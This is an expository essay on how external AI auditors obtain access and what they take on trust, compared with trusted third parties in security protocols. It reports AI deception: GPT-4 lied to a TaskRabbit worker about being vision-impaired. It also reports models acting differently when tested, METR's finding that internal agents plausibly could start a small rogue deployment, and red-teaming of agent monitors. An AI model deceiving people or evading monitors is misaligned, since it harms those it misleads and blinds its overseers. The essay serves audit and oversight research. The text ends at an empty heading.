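# Trust assumptions and information access for external AI auditors

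## External auditors, the companies they examine and the people who rely on them

An external auditor of artificial intelligence is a person or organization outside an AI company that examines the company's models or practices and reports a conclusion to others. These companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and keep much of what they know about them private. Customers, insurers, investors, regulators and members of the public must decide how far to trust those models, but few can examine them directly, so an auditor does it on their behalf. The value of the auditor's conclusion depends on how much the company let the auditor see and how much the auditor had to take on the company's word.

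The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and assessment covers both activities. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party, done to give assurance that a statement is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. A "frontier AI audit" also requires deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments in early 2026 did not meet that requirement because they relied on public information and public products. In common usage, "auditor" can mean anyone who does such work from outside, and those who mainly test models are usually called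 "evaluators".

### The parties

The developer builds the model and holds nearly all the evidence about it: the weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds), the training data, the logs of what the model has done, and the internal test results. It also employs the people who know why they made each decision. Developers examine their own models, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on that alone. First, a company's own people cannot foresee every risk, and a close-knit team tends to suppress its doubts. Second, the company competes on speed and capability while it judges whether its own product is too risky to release, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

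Auditors include nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and SecureBio, consulting firms such as Accenture, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Any access they get to non-public information is usually governed by a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely learn. Their position differs from that of a trusted third party in a security protocol, a participant that must behave correctly for the others to be secure.

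The relying party is whoever acts on the auditor's conclusion, such as a regulator deciding whether to intervene, a board deciding whether to release a model, or a hospital deciding whether to buy one. An insurer wants figures it can use to set a price, while a buyer mostly wants to avoid repeating the whole examination. Neither can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one unless the auditor discloses its access and methods.

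Unlike a set of accounts, an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that evaluators are losing the ability to study models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. The two statements are compatible, but Selsam's concern applies to any of Mallen's evidence that comes from tests.

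### A claim that outsiders cannot check

Suppose a developer announces, "Our internal agents cannot cause serious harm unnoticed." An agent is a model that carries out long tasks largely on its own, writing and running code and using other software. Internal agents are those the company uses itself, sometimes before releasing the model to the public and sometimes without ever releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

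The developer in the example may be sincere and have good evidence, but the relying party has only the developer's sentence. Publishing a full description of the monitoring would inform the relying party but would also help anyone who wanted to evade it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore proposes to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Companies have an obvious interest in defining confidential information broadly, but Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, also accept that many details should stay confidential.

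An auditor only partly closes the gap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but received four; under a voluntary standard among evaluators, such work often needs at least twenty. Auditors can also have too much material to review. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site at OpenAI and had so much to go through that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they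 rated significantly worse than that of human researchers.

The developer holds the evidence, the auditor sees part of it, and the relying party reads what the auditor is allowed to publish. Because of these gaps, an audit relies on trust assumptions, which are statements that it has not verified but that must be true for its conclusion to follow. Examples are "the model we tested is the model the staff use" and "the logs we received are complete."

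### Testing a model, reviewing a risk assessment, auditing an organisation

People use the word "audit" for at least three activities, and each would bear on the example claim differently.

Testing a model means giving it questions or tasks and analysing what it does. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure how it tends to behave. METR ran such an evaluation on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September 2026. For the example claim, a test might show whether an agent can disguise a change to a piece of software. It would not reveal much about whether anybody at the company would catch the change, and Mallen cautions that test results are seldom good evidence about other settings.

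An auditor reviewing a risk assessment checks whether the developer's evidence and reasoning support its conclusion that some risk is low or under control. METR (2026) did this for the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the automation of research and development. In an updated version of the review, METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, but METR held that the survey showed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Such a finding concerns the developer's argument, so the conclusion may still be true. A favourable review would not have proved the conclusion either, because the reviewer starts from what the developer chose to discuss.

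Auditing an organisation means examining its practices, including who may run which agents, what the monitoring covers, who receives an alarm and what happens next. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, so an auditor who examines only one of these can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* divides the field into evaluations of AI systems and audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. An auditor can evaluate a system's behaviour with little more than access to the model, but the other audits depend on access to plans, records and people inside the company.

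The example claim is about an organisation, so testing a model can help check it but cannot settle it. The claim also covers a period of time, because agents and monitoring systems change. METR (2026) concluded from its own work that, for risks from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend), periodically assessing a company looks much more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model at its public release.

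### Three kinds of access

Access limits what an auditor can do in any of these activities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes two terms from software testing and adds a third.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For instance, the auditor could give one of the developer's agents a task in which it has a chance to delete its own activity log, repeat the task several hundred times and count the deletions.

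White-box access lets the auditor inspect or compute with the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it calculates while producing an output). It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The auditor could fine-tune the agent on tasks that call for concealment to find out whether it has a skill that ordinary prompts didn't bring out.

Outside-the-box access lets auditors learn about the model from training data, code, documents, logs and staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, the company supplied the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also answered questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews.

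Casper and colleagues call intermediate forms of access grey-box. An auditor might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, or might run any computation on the weights without being able to copy them. The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, is hard to classify. It is output, but developers often hide it from ordinary users, so an auditor with "black-box access" may or may not have it.

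One of these kinds of access does not necessarily include another. An auditor with the full weights but no documents can attack the model in every known way without knowing which teams use it or what the monitors record. Documents could supply that information, but an auditor who had all of them and no access to the model would have to trust the developer's test results.

### What it would take to check the claim

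Taking the example claim phrase by phrase gives a list of what an outsider would need.

| Part of the claim | What an outsider would need | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| "our internal agents" | A complete list of the models and agents at work inside the company, unreleased ones included, with the permissions that each one has | Outside-the-box |
| "cannot" | The ability to run those same models, read their chains of thought and bring out the most they can do, by further training if necessary | Black-box and white-box |
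| "serious harm" | The developer's written threshold, and the incidents that it placed below the threshold | Outside-the-box |
| "unnoticed" | Complete logs, the share of agent activity that the monitors cover, permission to try to evade the monitors, and records of how staff responded to alarms | Outside-the-box, plus live tests of the monitoring |
| The claim as a whole | Private conversations with staff, and evidence that the models and monitors under examination are the ones in use and remain so | Outside-the-box |

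The list is close to what evaluators have asked for. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, METR said independent investigators would need to run all the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. One of the assignments that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 nearly matches the example. Apollo Research is to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the evidence as selected models (some unreleased), training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions.

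METR has already tested a claim of this type across several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially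 within months.

That finding counts more against "unnoticed" than against "serious harm", since a small rogue deployment might do little damage before somebody found it. METR staff have also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents at Anthropic and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, three weeks attacking those at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These exercises show that an auditor cannot assume a company will detect harmful behavior just because it has a monitoring system, but they do not show that harm has gone unnoticed, because skilled people who set out to evade a monitor may succeed where an agent would not try.

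### From the GPT-4 tests to evaluators inside companies

In 2023 OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how ARC tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. The tasks included conducting a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one exchange the model asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

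ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. But it could not fine-tune the model, and it did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI conceded in its report that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the released version. The missing version mattered to some degree, since the released model completed three more tasks than the early one when the evaluators later tested it.

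ARC published its own account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), on 17 March 2023, and the team took the name METR that December. Many readers took the episode for an audit. METR has since said that it did not audit GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which it had tested in a similar way, and called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally committed to letting the results affect a release, and METR had too little access for a proper evaluation. Except for the limited access, these problems concerned the evaluator's relationship with the developer and the public, so better tests would not have fixed them.

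The argument in 2024 was largely about access. Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model. They quoted the opposing view from Google, which told European legislators in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than direct access to source code. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which hoped to carry out such audits. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

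By late 2026, the question had become how much access evaluators could get inside a company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within the developer and use its internal systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

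## How an AI auditor differs from a trusted third party in a security protocol

An AI auditor stands between a developer and a relying party who cannot check each other's statements, so people readily call it a trusted third party. The term has a more exact meaning in security protocols, which are fixed sequences of messages that let people or computers do something, such as agree on a secret key, despite an attacker. A trusted third party has a defined role in that sequence. An auditor's role is partly similar, but the auditor receives evidence in a different way, and its failure does a different kind of damage.

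### What "trusted" means in computer security

Security engineers call a component "trusted" to say that a system depends on it, not to praise it as in everyday English. Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a widely used textbook, adopts a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. A security policy is a short statement of what a system must protect, such as a bank's rule that two managers must authorize every transaction over $1,000,000. Anderson gives the example of an NSA employee who secretly sells cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted because the agency's secrets depend on him, but he is not trustworthy.

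*Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (Szabo, 2001) passes on a suggestion from Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others that designers replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". An audit creates or leaves in place several such vulnerabilities. A hospital that buys a model relying on an audit is vulnerable to the auditor, whose mistake could lead to a bad purchase. The auditor is vulnerable to the developer, which supplies most of the evidence. The developer is also vulnerable to an auditor with access to model weights or trade secrets, because a leak would break the developer's security policy.

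*Security Engineering* also separates mechanism from assurance. Mechanisms are the ciphers, access controls and other machinery that carry out a policy. The book defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. A trusted third party is usually part of the mechanism, and the protocol cannot work without it. An auditor mostly provides assurance about machinery that somebody else built and runs, and the developer's agents and monitors would work the same way without the auditor.

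### A key server, message by message

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) describes one of the best-known trusted third parties. Two people, Alice and Bob, want to communicate over a large network but share no secret key. The paper assumes that each has a secure computer, and that an intruder can place a computer in every communication path and copy, alter, replay or forge messages. The trusted third party is an authentication server, which shares one long-term secret key with Alice and another with Bob, and uses these to give them a new key for their conversation.

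The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Needham Schroeder Symmetric Key* sets out the protocol in five lines. A and B are the names of Alice and Bob. Alice shares the key Kas with the server, Bob shares the key Kbs with the server, and Kab is the new conversation key. Na and Nb are nonces, numbers used only once. {X}K means X encrypted with the key K.

| Message | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
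| 1. Alice to the server | A, B, Na | Alice asks for a key to use with Bob and adds a nonce |
| 2. Server to Alice | {Na, B, Kab, {Kab, A}Kbs}Kas | The server sends the new key to Alice, with a sealed packet that only Bob can open |
| 3. Alice to Bob | {Kab, A}Kbs | Alice forwards the packet, which gives Bob the key and her name |
| 4. Bob to Alice | {Nb}Kab | Bob challenges Alice to show that she has the key now |
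| 5. Alice to Bob | {Nb − 1}Kab | Alice subtracts one from Bob's nonce and returns it, which requires the key |

Every field is necessary. If message 2 did not contain Bob's name, an intruder could change the name in message 1 to his own, and Alice would then share a key with him while believing she was talking to Bob. If it did not contain Alice's nonce, the intruder could substitute an old message 2 and make her reuse an old key.

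The server receives only two names and a nonce. It already holds both long-term keys, and it creates the conversation key. It takes no part after message 2, but whoever controls it could decrypt the conversation that follows. That person could also impersonate Bob to Alice or Alice to Bob, give the key to an outsider, or refuse to answer. Alice and Bob rely on the server to create a fresh, unpredictable key and to keep it from everyone except the holders of the two long-term keys, but not to establish that Bob is honest or that what he later writes is true.

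In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco found a flaw in the protocol that an intruder can exploit without any misconduct by the server. The intruder records message 3 from one conversation, later obtains that conversation's key, and sends the message to Bob again. Bob finds Alice's name and the key in it and issues his challenge, which the intruder can answer because he has the key. Alice's nonce in message 2 shows her that the key is new, but nothing in message 3 shows this to Bob. *Authentication Revisited* acknowledged that an enemy could keep impersonating Alice indefinitely and discussed a solution. Kerberos, a later system built on the protocol, puts a timestamp in the message.

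An audit report can mislead in the same way. The auditor's statement may have been correct about the model tested in March, but a customer may read it in September, after the developer has replaced the model or given it new permissions. A date and a version identifier in the report work like the timestamp in message 3, provided that the customer can tell which version is now in use.

The history of the protocol also shows that an exact specification lets outsiders look for mistakes, though it does not make a protocol secure. Denning and Sacco found the flaw by reading the five messages, without inspecting anybody's server. Needham and Schroeder's second protocol, which uses public keys, had a different flaw that Gavin Lowe published in 1995, seventeen years after the original paper. An auditor's procedure is seldom specified exactly enough for outsiders to check it this way.

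### Certificate authorities and arbiters

A third party can do its job with much less power than the key server has. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt messages to that person, and a matching secret key, which decrypts them. The server in Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol only signs statements of the form "this is Bob's public key", so it does not need to hold Alice's or Bob's secret keys. Needham and Schroeder noted that an operator could prepare each statement once, outside the server, when a person registers their key.

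A certificate authority works in a similar way. It signs certificates that bind a public key to a name, such as a website's address, and browsers use them to decide whether they have reached the right site. The authority examines the applicant's public key and evidence of its identity. It does not need the site's secret key and takes no part in the later communication. It can refuse or revoke a certificate, and it can issue a false one. The authority vouches only for the link between the key and the name, so a fraudulent shop can hold a valid certificate for its own address.

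A false certificate can still do great harm. In June 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and then used its systems to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Attackers used some of these to place themselves between Iranian users and Gmail. In September the Dutch government took over running DigiNotar's systems, and the company went bankrupt. Needham and Schroeder had wanted each server to have "no effect for good or ill" on people who relied on other servers, so that one "shoddy authenticator" could not upset the whole system. The web's certificate system did not contain failures in that way, so a breach at a Dutch company exposed people in Iran who were using an American mail service.

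The arbiter in a fair exchange takes part even less. Suppose Alice will give Bob an electronic cheque for an electronic airline ticket, and both are digital signatures. Whoever sends first risks getting nothing back. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner have a player first send the signature in an encrypted form that only the arbiter can open, though the recipient can verify that it contains the right signature. If both players then behave properly, they exchange the signatures without contacting the arbiter. If one of them cheats or crashes, the other takes the encrypted signature to the arbiter, who ensures a fair outcome.

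The arbiter learns nothing about a trouble-free exchange, but in a dispute it decides who gets what. Asokan and colleagues assume that it is always honest and eventually available. As *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting* points out, their formal model did not consider a dishonest third party, although they used the same strategy in a companion contract-signing protocol in which a cheating third party is eventually detected. Leaving the arbiter out of ordinary exchanges also has a drawback. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely contract-signing protocol of this kind, a player who behaves optimistically gives the opponent an advantage.

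Like the arbiter in a fair exchange, outside investigators of an AI incident are called in after something goes wrong. Their work is harder because they depend on whatever logs the developer happened to keep and chooses to hand over. The parties to a fair exchange commit to the evidence before any dispute begins, in a form that each can verify.

### The imaginary party that never fails

Cryptographers also use a trusted third party that nobody intends to build. In secure multiparty computation, people who distrust one another want to compute something from their private data, such as the highest of their sealed bids, without revealing the data. The participants hold inputs x₁ to xₘ, and a function f, fixed in advance, determines what each should receive.

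An ideal functionality is an imaginary, incorruptible party that receives each participant's input in private, computes f, and returns to each participant only that participant's output. Szabo (1997), in *The God Protocols*, likened it to a deity who is on everybody's side and keeps everyone's secrets. The real protocol has no such party, only messages among the participants, but the imaginary party is the standard for judging it.

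Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* gives the standard definition of security. A protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary that controls some participants in the real protocol, there is an adversary attacking the ideal version that produces results no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones. The results include the outputs of both the honest participants and the adversary. An attacker can therefore do no more harm in the real protocol than in the ideal version, where the incorruptible party exists.

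Even in the ideal world, a corrupt participant may send the incorruptible party a false input, and the definition of security does not count this as a breach. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 internal agents, 40 of them tried to switch off their own logging, and the agreed function is the share of agents that did so. If the developer submits all the records, the answer is 4 percent. If it removes 35 of the 40 records that show an attempt, the incorruptible party receives 965 records, finds 5 attempts and correctly computes a share of about 0.5 percent, roughly an eighth of the true figure.

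A corrupt participant may also see its own output first and stop the honest participants from receiving theirs. Aumann and Lindell allow for this because real protocols often cannot prevent someone from quitting early. A developer has the same power if it can read an audit report before outsiders do and withhold permission to publish. METR's early tests of GPT-4, done under a confidentiality agreement, are an example.

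### Where the auditor differs

The comparison below uses the key server as an example of a real trusted third party and the ideal functionality as the imaginary standard. The last column describes a typical audit of a frontier developer, though individual contracts may give an auditor more or less power.

| | Key server | Ideal functionality | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the inputs? | Alice sends two names and a nonce; the server already holds the keys | Each participant supplies its own | The developer supplies most of them; the auditor adds test results and interviews |
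| Are the inputs complete? | Yes, because the protocol lists everything the server needs | Yes in form, but a participant may lie | Often unknown, because the developer also controls the records that would reveal a gap |
| Does an exact specification exist? | Yes, in five messages | Yes, the function f | Only for parts of the work; the auditor decides which tests to run and when the evidence is sufficient |
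| Can anyone check the output? | Alice can check the name and the nonce, but not whether the server leaked the key | Nobody needs to, because it is correct by assumption | Another auditor with the same access can check some of it; most relying parties cannot |
| What power does it have to alter or block? | It can impersonate its clients, expose their conversations or refuse service | None beyond computing f | Usually none over the model; it can withhold a favourable conclusion |
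| What does its failure break? | Secrecy and authentication for its clients | Nothing, because it cannot fail by definition | The relying party's grounds for a decision, and the developer's secrets if the auditor leaks them |
| Who relies on it? | Alice and Bob, who take part | The participants who supplied the inputs | Mainly outsiders who supplied nothing and took no part |

The deepest difference is in their inputs. The key server doesn't need to investigate anything, because it already knows its clients' keys and Alice has no reason to misstate the name of the person she wants to reach. An auditor has to find out which agents exist, whether the logs cover all of them and whether anybody changed the monitoring last week, and the party that has this information is the one being audited.

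Specifications cause trouble even in conventional security, partly because people disagree about what the system is. Anderson lists six meanings of "system", ranging from a single component, such as a smartcard, to all the hardware, software, staff, management and customers. Vendors and evaluators tend to use the narrowest meaning, while businesses tend to use the widest. He describes systems that were advertised or even certified as secure because their hardware was secure, but that failed badly when they ran a particular application. An AI auditor who tests a bare model and reports on "the system" could lead readers to make the same mistake.

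An auditor's failure also does damage in a different way. When DigiNotar issued false certificates, it created a new opening for attackers. When an auditor overlooks a dangerous agent, the danger already exists, and the mistake matters because somebody acts on it, for instance by releasing the model or dropping a safeguard. The mistake can therefore go unnoticed for years if no accident exposes it, whereas a key server that hands out wrong keys may soon cause conversations to fail.

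### What kind of adversary is a developer?

A protocol's designer must decide how badly the participants might behave. Aumann and Lindell begin with two traditional models. A semi-honest adversary follows every instruction but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may do anything. Protocols that protect only against semi-honest participants are efficient but give a weak guarantee, while protocols that protect against malicious ones can be too inefficient to use.

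A semi-honest developer would give the auditor the right model and all the logs the contract requires. It might still study the auditor's questions to prepare for the next audit, perhaps by training its models on similar tasks. A malicious developer would forge logs, coach staff or substitute a safer model, regardless of what would happen if it were caught.

Aumann and Lindell add a third model, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think it fits many business, political and diplomatic settings, where one cannot assume honesty but companies and institutions cannot tolerate the embarrassment and lost reputation of being caught. Their guarantee is that honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a number greater than 0 and at most 1 called the deterrence factor.

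Their basic two-party protocol shows how this works. One side prepares a scrambled version of a computation, and the other side cannot see whether it is correct. The first side therefore prepares two versions, and the second side picks one at random to open and inspect. If one version is bad, the chance of discovery is even, so ε is 1/2. With ten versions, nine of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10. The order matters because a cheat must prepare every version before learning which ones the other side will inspect. An auditor who announces in January which week of logs the audit will cover in March gives up this advantage.

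The covert model is the best of the three for planning an audit. Developers gain from a favourable report and control most of the evidence, but they also depend on investors, customers and governments, so an exposed forgery would do them serious harm. Designing for a covert adversary does not imply that any developer is cheating, just as requiring two signatures at a bank does not imply that its managers are dishonest. The semi-honest model may well describe how most developers behave most of the time, but an audit that depends on it cannot do much to reassure anyone who doubts the developer's good faith. The malicious model suits some cases, such as a company that would collapse if the truth came out and therefore has little reputation left to protect.

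How large ε must be depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Suppose a developer would gain G by hiding a bad result and lose L if the auditor discovered it. On average, the developer benefits from hiding it when (1 − ε)G is greater than εL, so the audit deters hiding only if ε exceeds G/(G + L). If L is four times G, ε must exceed 1/5. A commercial race that makes an early release more valuable increases G, which raises the necessary ε.

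An auditor can sometimes estimate ε. Suppose the auditor learns of 50 randomly chosen agent runs from a source the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's records, and asks the developer for the log of each run. If the developer has removed 5 percent of its logs, the chance that at least one of the 50 is missing is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If it has removed only 0.5 percent, the chance falls to about 22 percent. Serious incidents are likely to be rare, so random sampling is least likely to detect the concealment that matters most. The auditor cannot make this estimate without an independent list of runs.

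Aumann and Lindell also explain why their protocol must itself detect cheating, rather than just ensure that cheating leaves traces someone could in principle find. The protocol must also announce that a participant cheated only if the participant really did. An audit rarely meets either condition. If a log is missing, the developer can often say that the system never recorded it or that the auditor's request did not cover it, and either explanation may be true. A vague request for evidence therefore weakens deterrence even when the auditor notices the gap. There is less room for such explanations when requests are precise and agreed in advance, and when the developer confirms in writing that its answers are complete.

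The model itself could also be an adversary. If it can recognize tests, it might misbehave only when it detects none, much like a covert adversary. An honest developer could then pass on evidence that its own model had distorted, and neither the developer's reputation nor its contract with the auditor would deter the model.

### Auditing the authorities

The DigiNotar break-in led Google engineers to propose Certificate Transparency, a standard under which public logs record the certificates that authorities issue. This arrangement resembles an AI audit more closely than a certificate authority does. The logs are append-only, meaning that an operator can add entries but cannot remove or rewrite old ones without detection, and anyone can check this mathematically. Monitors check the logs for suspicious entries. If a monitor finds a certificate for a company's website that the company never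 requested, the company can report it. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging.

In this comparison, the developer corresponds to the certificate authority and the auditor to the monitor. The developer and the certificate authority both issue statements that outsiders have to rely on, such as "this model cannot help to build a weapon" or "this key belongs to this bank". A monitor issues no certificates and cannot alter or block a connection, so a monitor that fails can leave a false certificate undiscovered but cannot create one. Several monitors can watch the same authority, so nobody has to rely on a single monitor. Needham and Schroeder mention a similar, older proposal by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to register every user with several authentication servers that check one another, as a defence against the corruption of any one server.

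An AI auditor has a harder job than a monitor, though. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognize a false one by comparing its orders with the log. An auditor has no comparable list for checking how dangerous a model is. The monitor's log is also public, while many of the developer's records have to stay confidential.

The browsers' rule is the most useful part of the comparison. Because major browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, an authority gains little by leaving one out. Few developers face an equivalent rule. A developer would face one if its computing systems ran an internal agent only after recording it in a log that the auditor could read and the developer could not alter. The auditor would still have to judge what the agents did, but would depend less on the developer's word that the list of agents was complete.

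### A trusted third party with a vague function?

One could argue that these differences are only matters of degree. On this view, an auditor receives inputs from the developer, applies a function and returns an output, just as the ideal functionality does. The function is "decide whether the risk is acceptably low", which nobody has yet managed to specify. Better standards would make it exact, and the auditor would then be an ordinary trusted third party that a cryptographic protocol might one day replace.

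This reply is right about some claims. There is an exact answer to whether the model the auditor tested is the same file as the one on the company's servers, and to whether the company used more than a stated amount of computing power in training, once everyone agrees how to count it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, could in principle take over part of the auditor's work on such questions. The reply is also right that the relying party is vulnerable to the auditor, which makes the auditor trusted in Anderson's sense, whatever the role is called.

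It fails for broader claims because the incorruptible party in the ideal functionality accepts whatever input it receives, as it did with the 965 records. This is true even when f is exact. Much of an auditor's skill lies in questioning the input, for example by comparing the logs with what staff say in private, or by noticing that a team is missing from the list and asking for its records too. Cryptographers do study ideal parties that interact over many rounds, so one could write follow-up questions into the function. But somebody would have to foresee those questions. The answers would also still come from people and machines under the developer's control, and a better definition of the function would not make them true.

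Cryptographers call a protocol secure because it matches an ideal party that computes a function f. An audit loses this guarantee if nobody can say what f is, because there is then nothing for the auditor's work to match. The relying party has to judge the auditor by other evidence, such as methods, access and past mistakes. The auditor therefore has to explain the conclusion, whereas the ideal party reveals only its output. This need to explain conflicts with the developer's demand for secrecy. The ideal party avoids the conflict only because everyone assumes that it is perfect.

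### Does an auditor add a security hole?

Szabo's objection goes further, because it implies that adding an auditor may make matters worse. He argues that designers who write "trusted third party" into a protocol introduce a security hole that somebody else must fix, usually at great expense. His main example is the certificate authority, a business he had worked in. Verisign, the most popular early authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the protocol software cost users a few dollars. Its procedure for identifying customers was also more vulnerable to attack than the cryptography around it.

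Szabo accepts some trusted third parties. He says the economy depends on companies such as Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, which allow strangers to deal with one another. He objects to designers who assume a new one will exist and don't count its costs. He also warns that auditors and lawyers favour arrangements that require their services, because they make their living from traditional controls. The same warning applies to AI evaluators who argue for more auditing. Their interest is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but it does not refute them.

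The argument is strongest where an institution has replaced a direct check that was available. In AI, the relying party usually starts with only the developer's own statement and is already vulnerable to the developer. Even an imperfect auditor who examines part of the evidence can reduce that vulnerability. But the auditor may leak what the developer disclosed, and a favourable report may persuade people to stop asking questions they would otherwise have pressed. The second risk is worst when the audit is shallow.

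Szabo's preferred remedy is to spread trust over several parties. In one scheme for anonymous messages, a message passes through a chain of relays, and the sender stays anonymous as long as any one relay is honest. Several independent auditors offer similar protection against bribery or incompetence, since one good auditor may catch what the others missed or concealed. This protection is weaker if the developer gives all of them the same incomplete logs. Adding auditors doesn't make them less vulnerable to the developer unless they obtain evidence through different channels.

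He also accepts that some vulnerabilities are not worth fixing. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, left users exposed to impostors when they first connected, and its designers accepted that small risk to avoid the burden of certificate authorities. A customer who uses a model for low-stakes work might likewise reasonably take the developer's word.

Szabo asks every designer to list the third parties on which a protocol depends and to specify what each one "is and is not expected to do". Martín Abadi and Roger Needham had already made it a rule that a protocol's designer should know which trust relations it depends on and why it needs them. Szabo concedes that no protocol is free of trust assumptions. For an AI audit, the list has to cover the auditor as well as the staff who chose the logs, the systems that recorded them and the model that produced the behaviour in them.

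## How to state what an audit takes on trust

In *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, Abadi and Needham wrote their rule about knowing a protocol's trust relations for protocol designers, but auditors can use it too. By trust they mean vulnerability to another party's misbehaviour. They add that it is usually difficult or impossible to verify the other party's good behaviour, in a passage quoted in a 2015 blog summary with the same title.

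Abadi and Needham also want designers to state the conditions for acting on a message, so that a reviewer can judge whether the conditions are acceptable. They observe that a statement of trust cannot be wrong, though it may be inappropriate. Two readers of an audit can likewise disagree about an assumption without either being wrong.

One of Abadi and Needham's examples shows how an unstated assumption can make a protocol insecure. Denning and Sacco, who found the flaw in Needham and Schroeder's protocol, proposed one in which Alice signs a new key and a timestamp, encrypts the result for Bob and sends it to him. The signed part does not name Bob, so he can remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed part again for Carol, and pose as Alice. Carol assumes that Alice meant the key for her, but nothing in the message supports that. Abadi and Needham's remedy is to put the names in the message.

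### The form of an audit's conclusion

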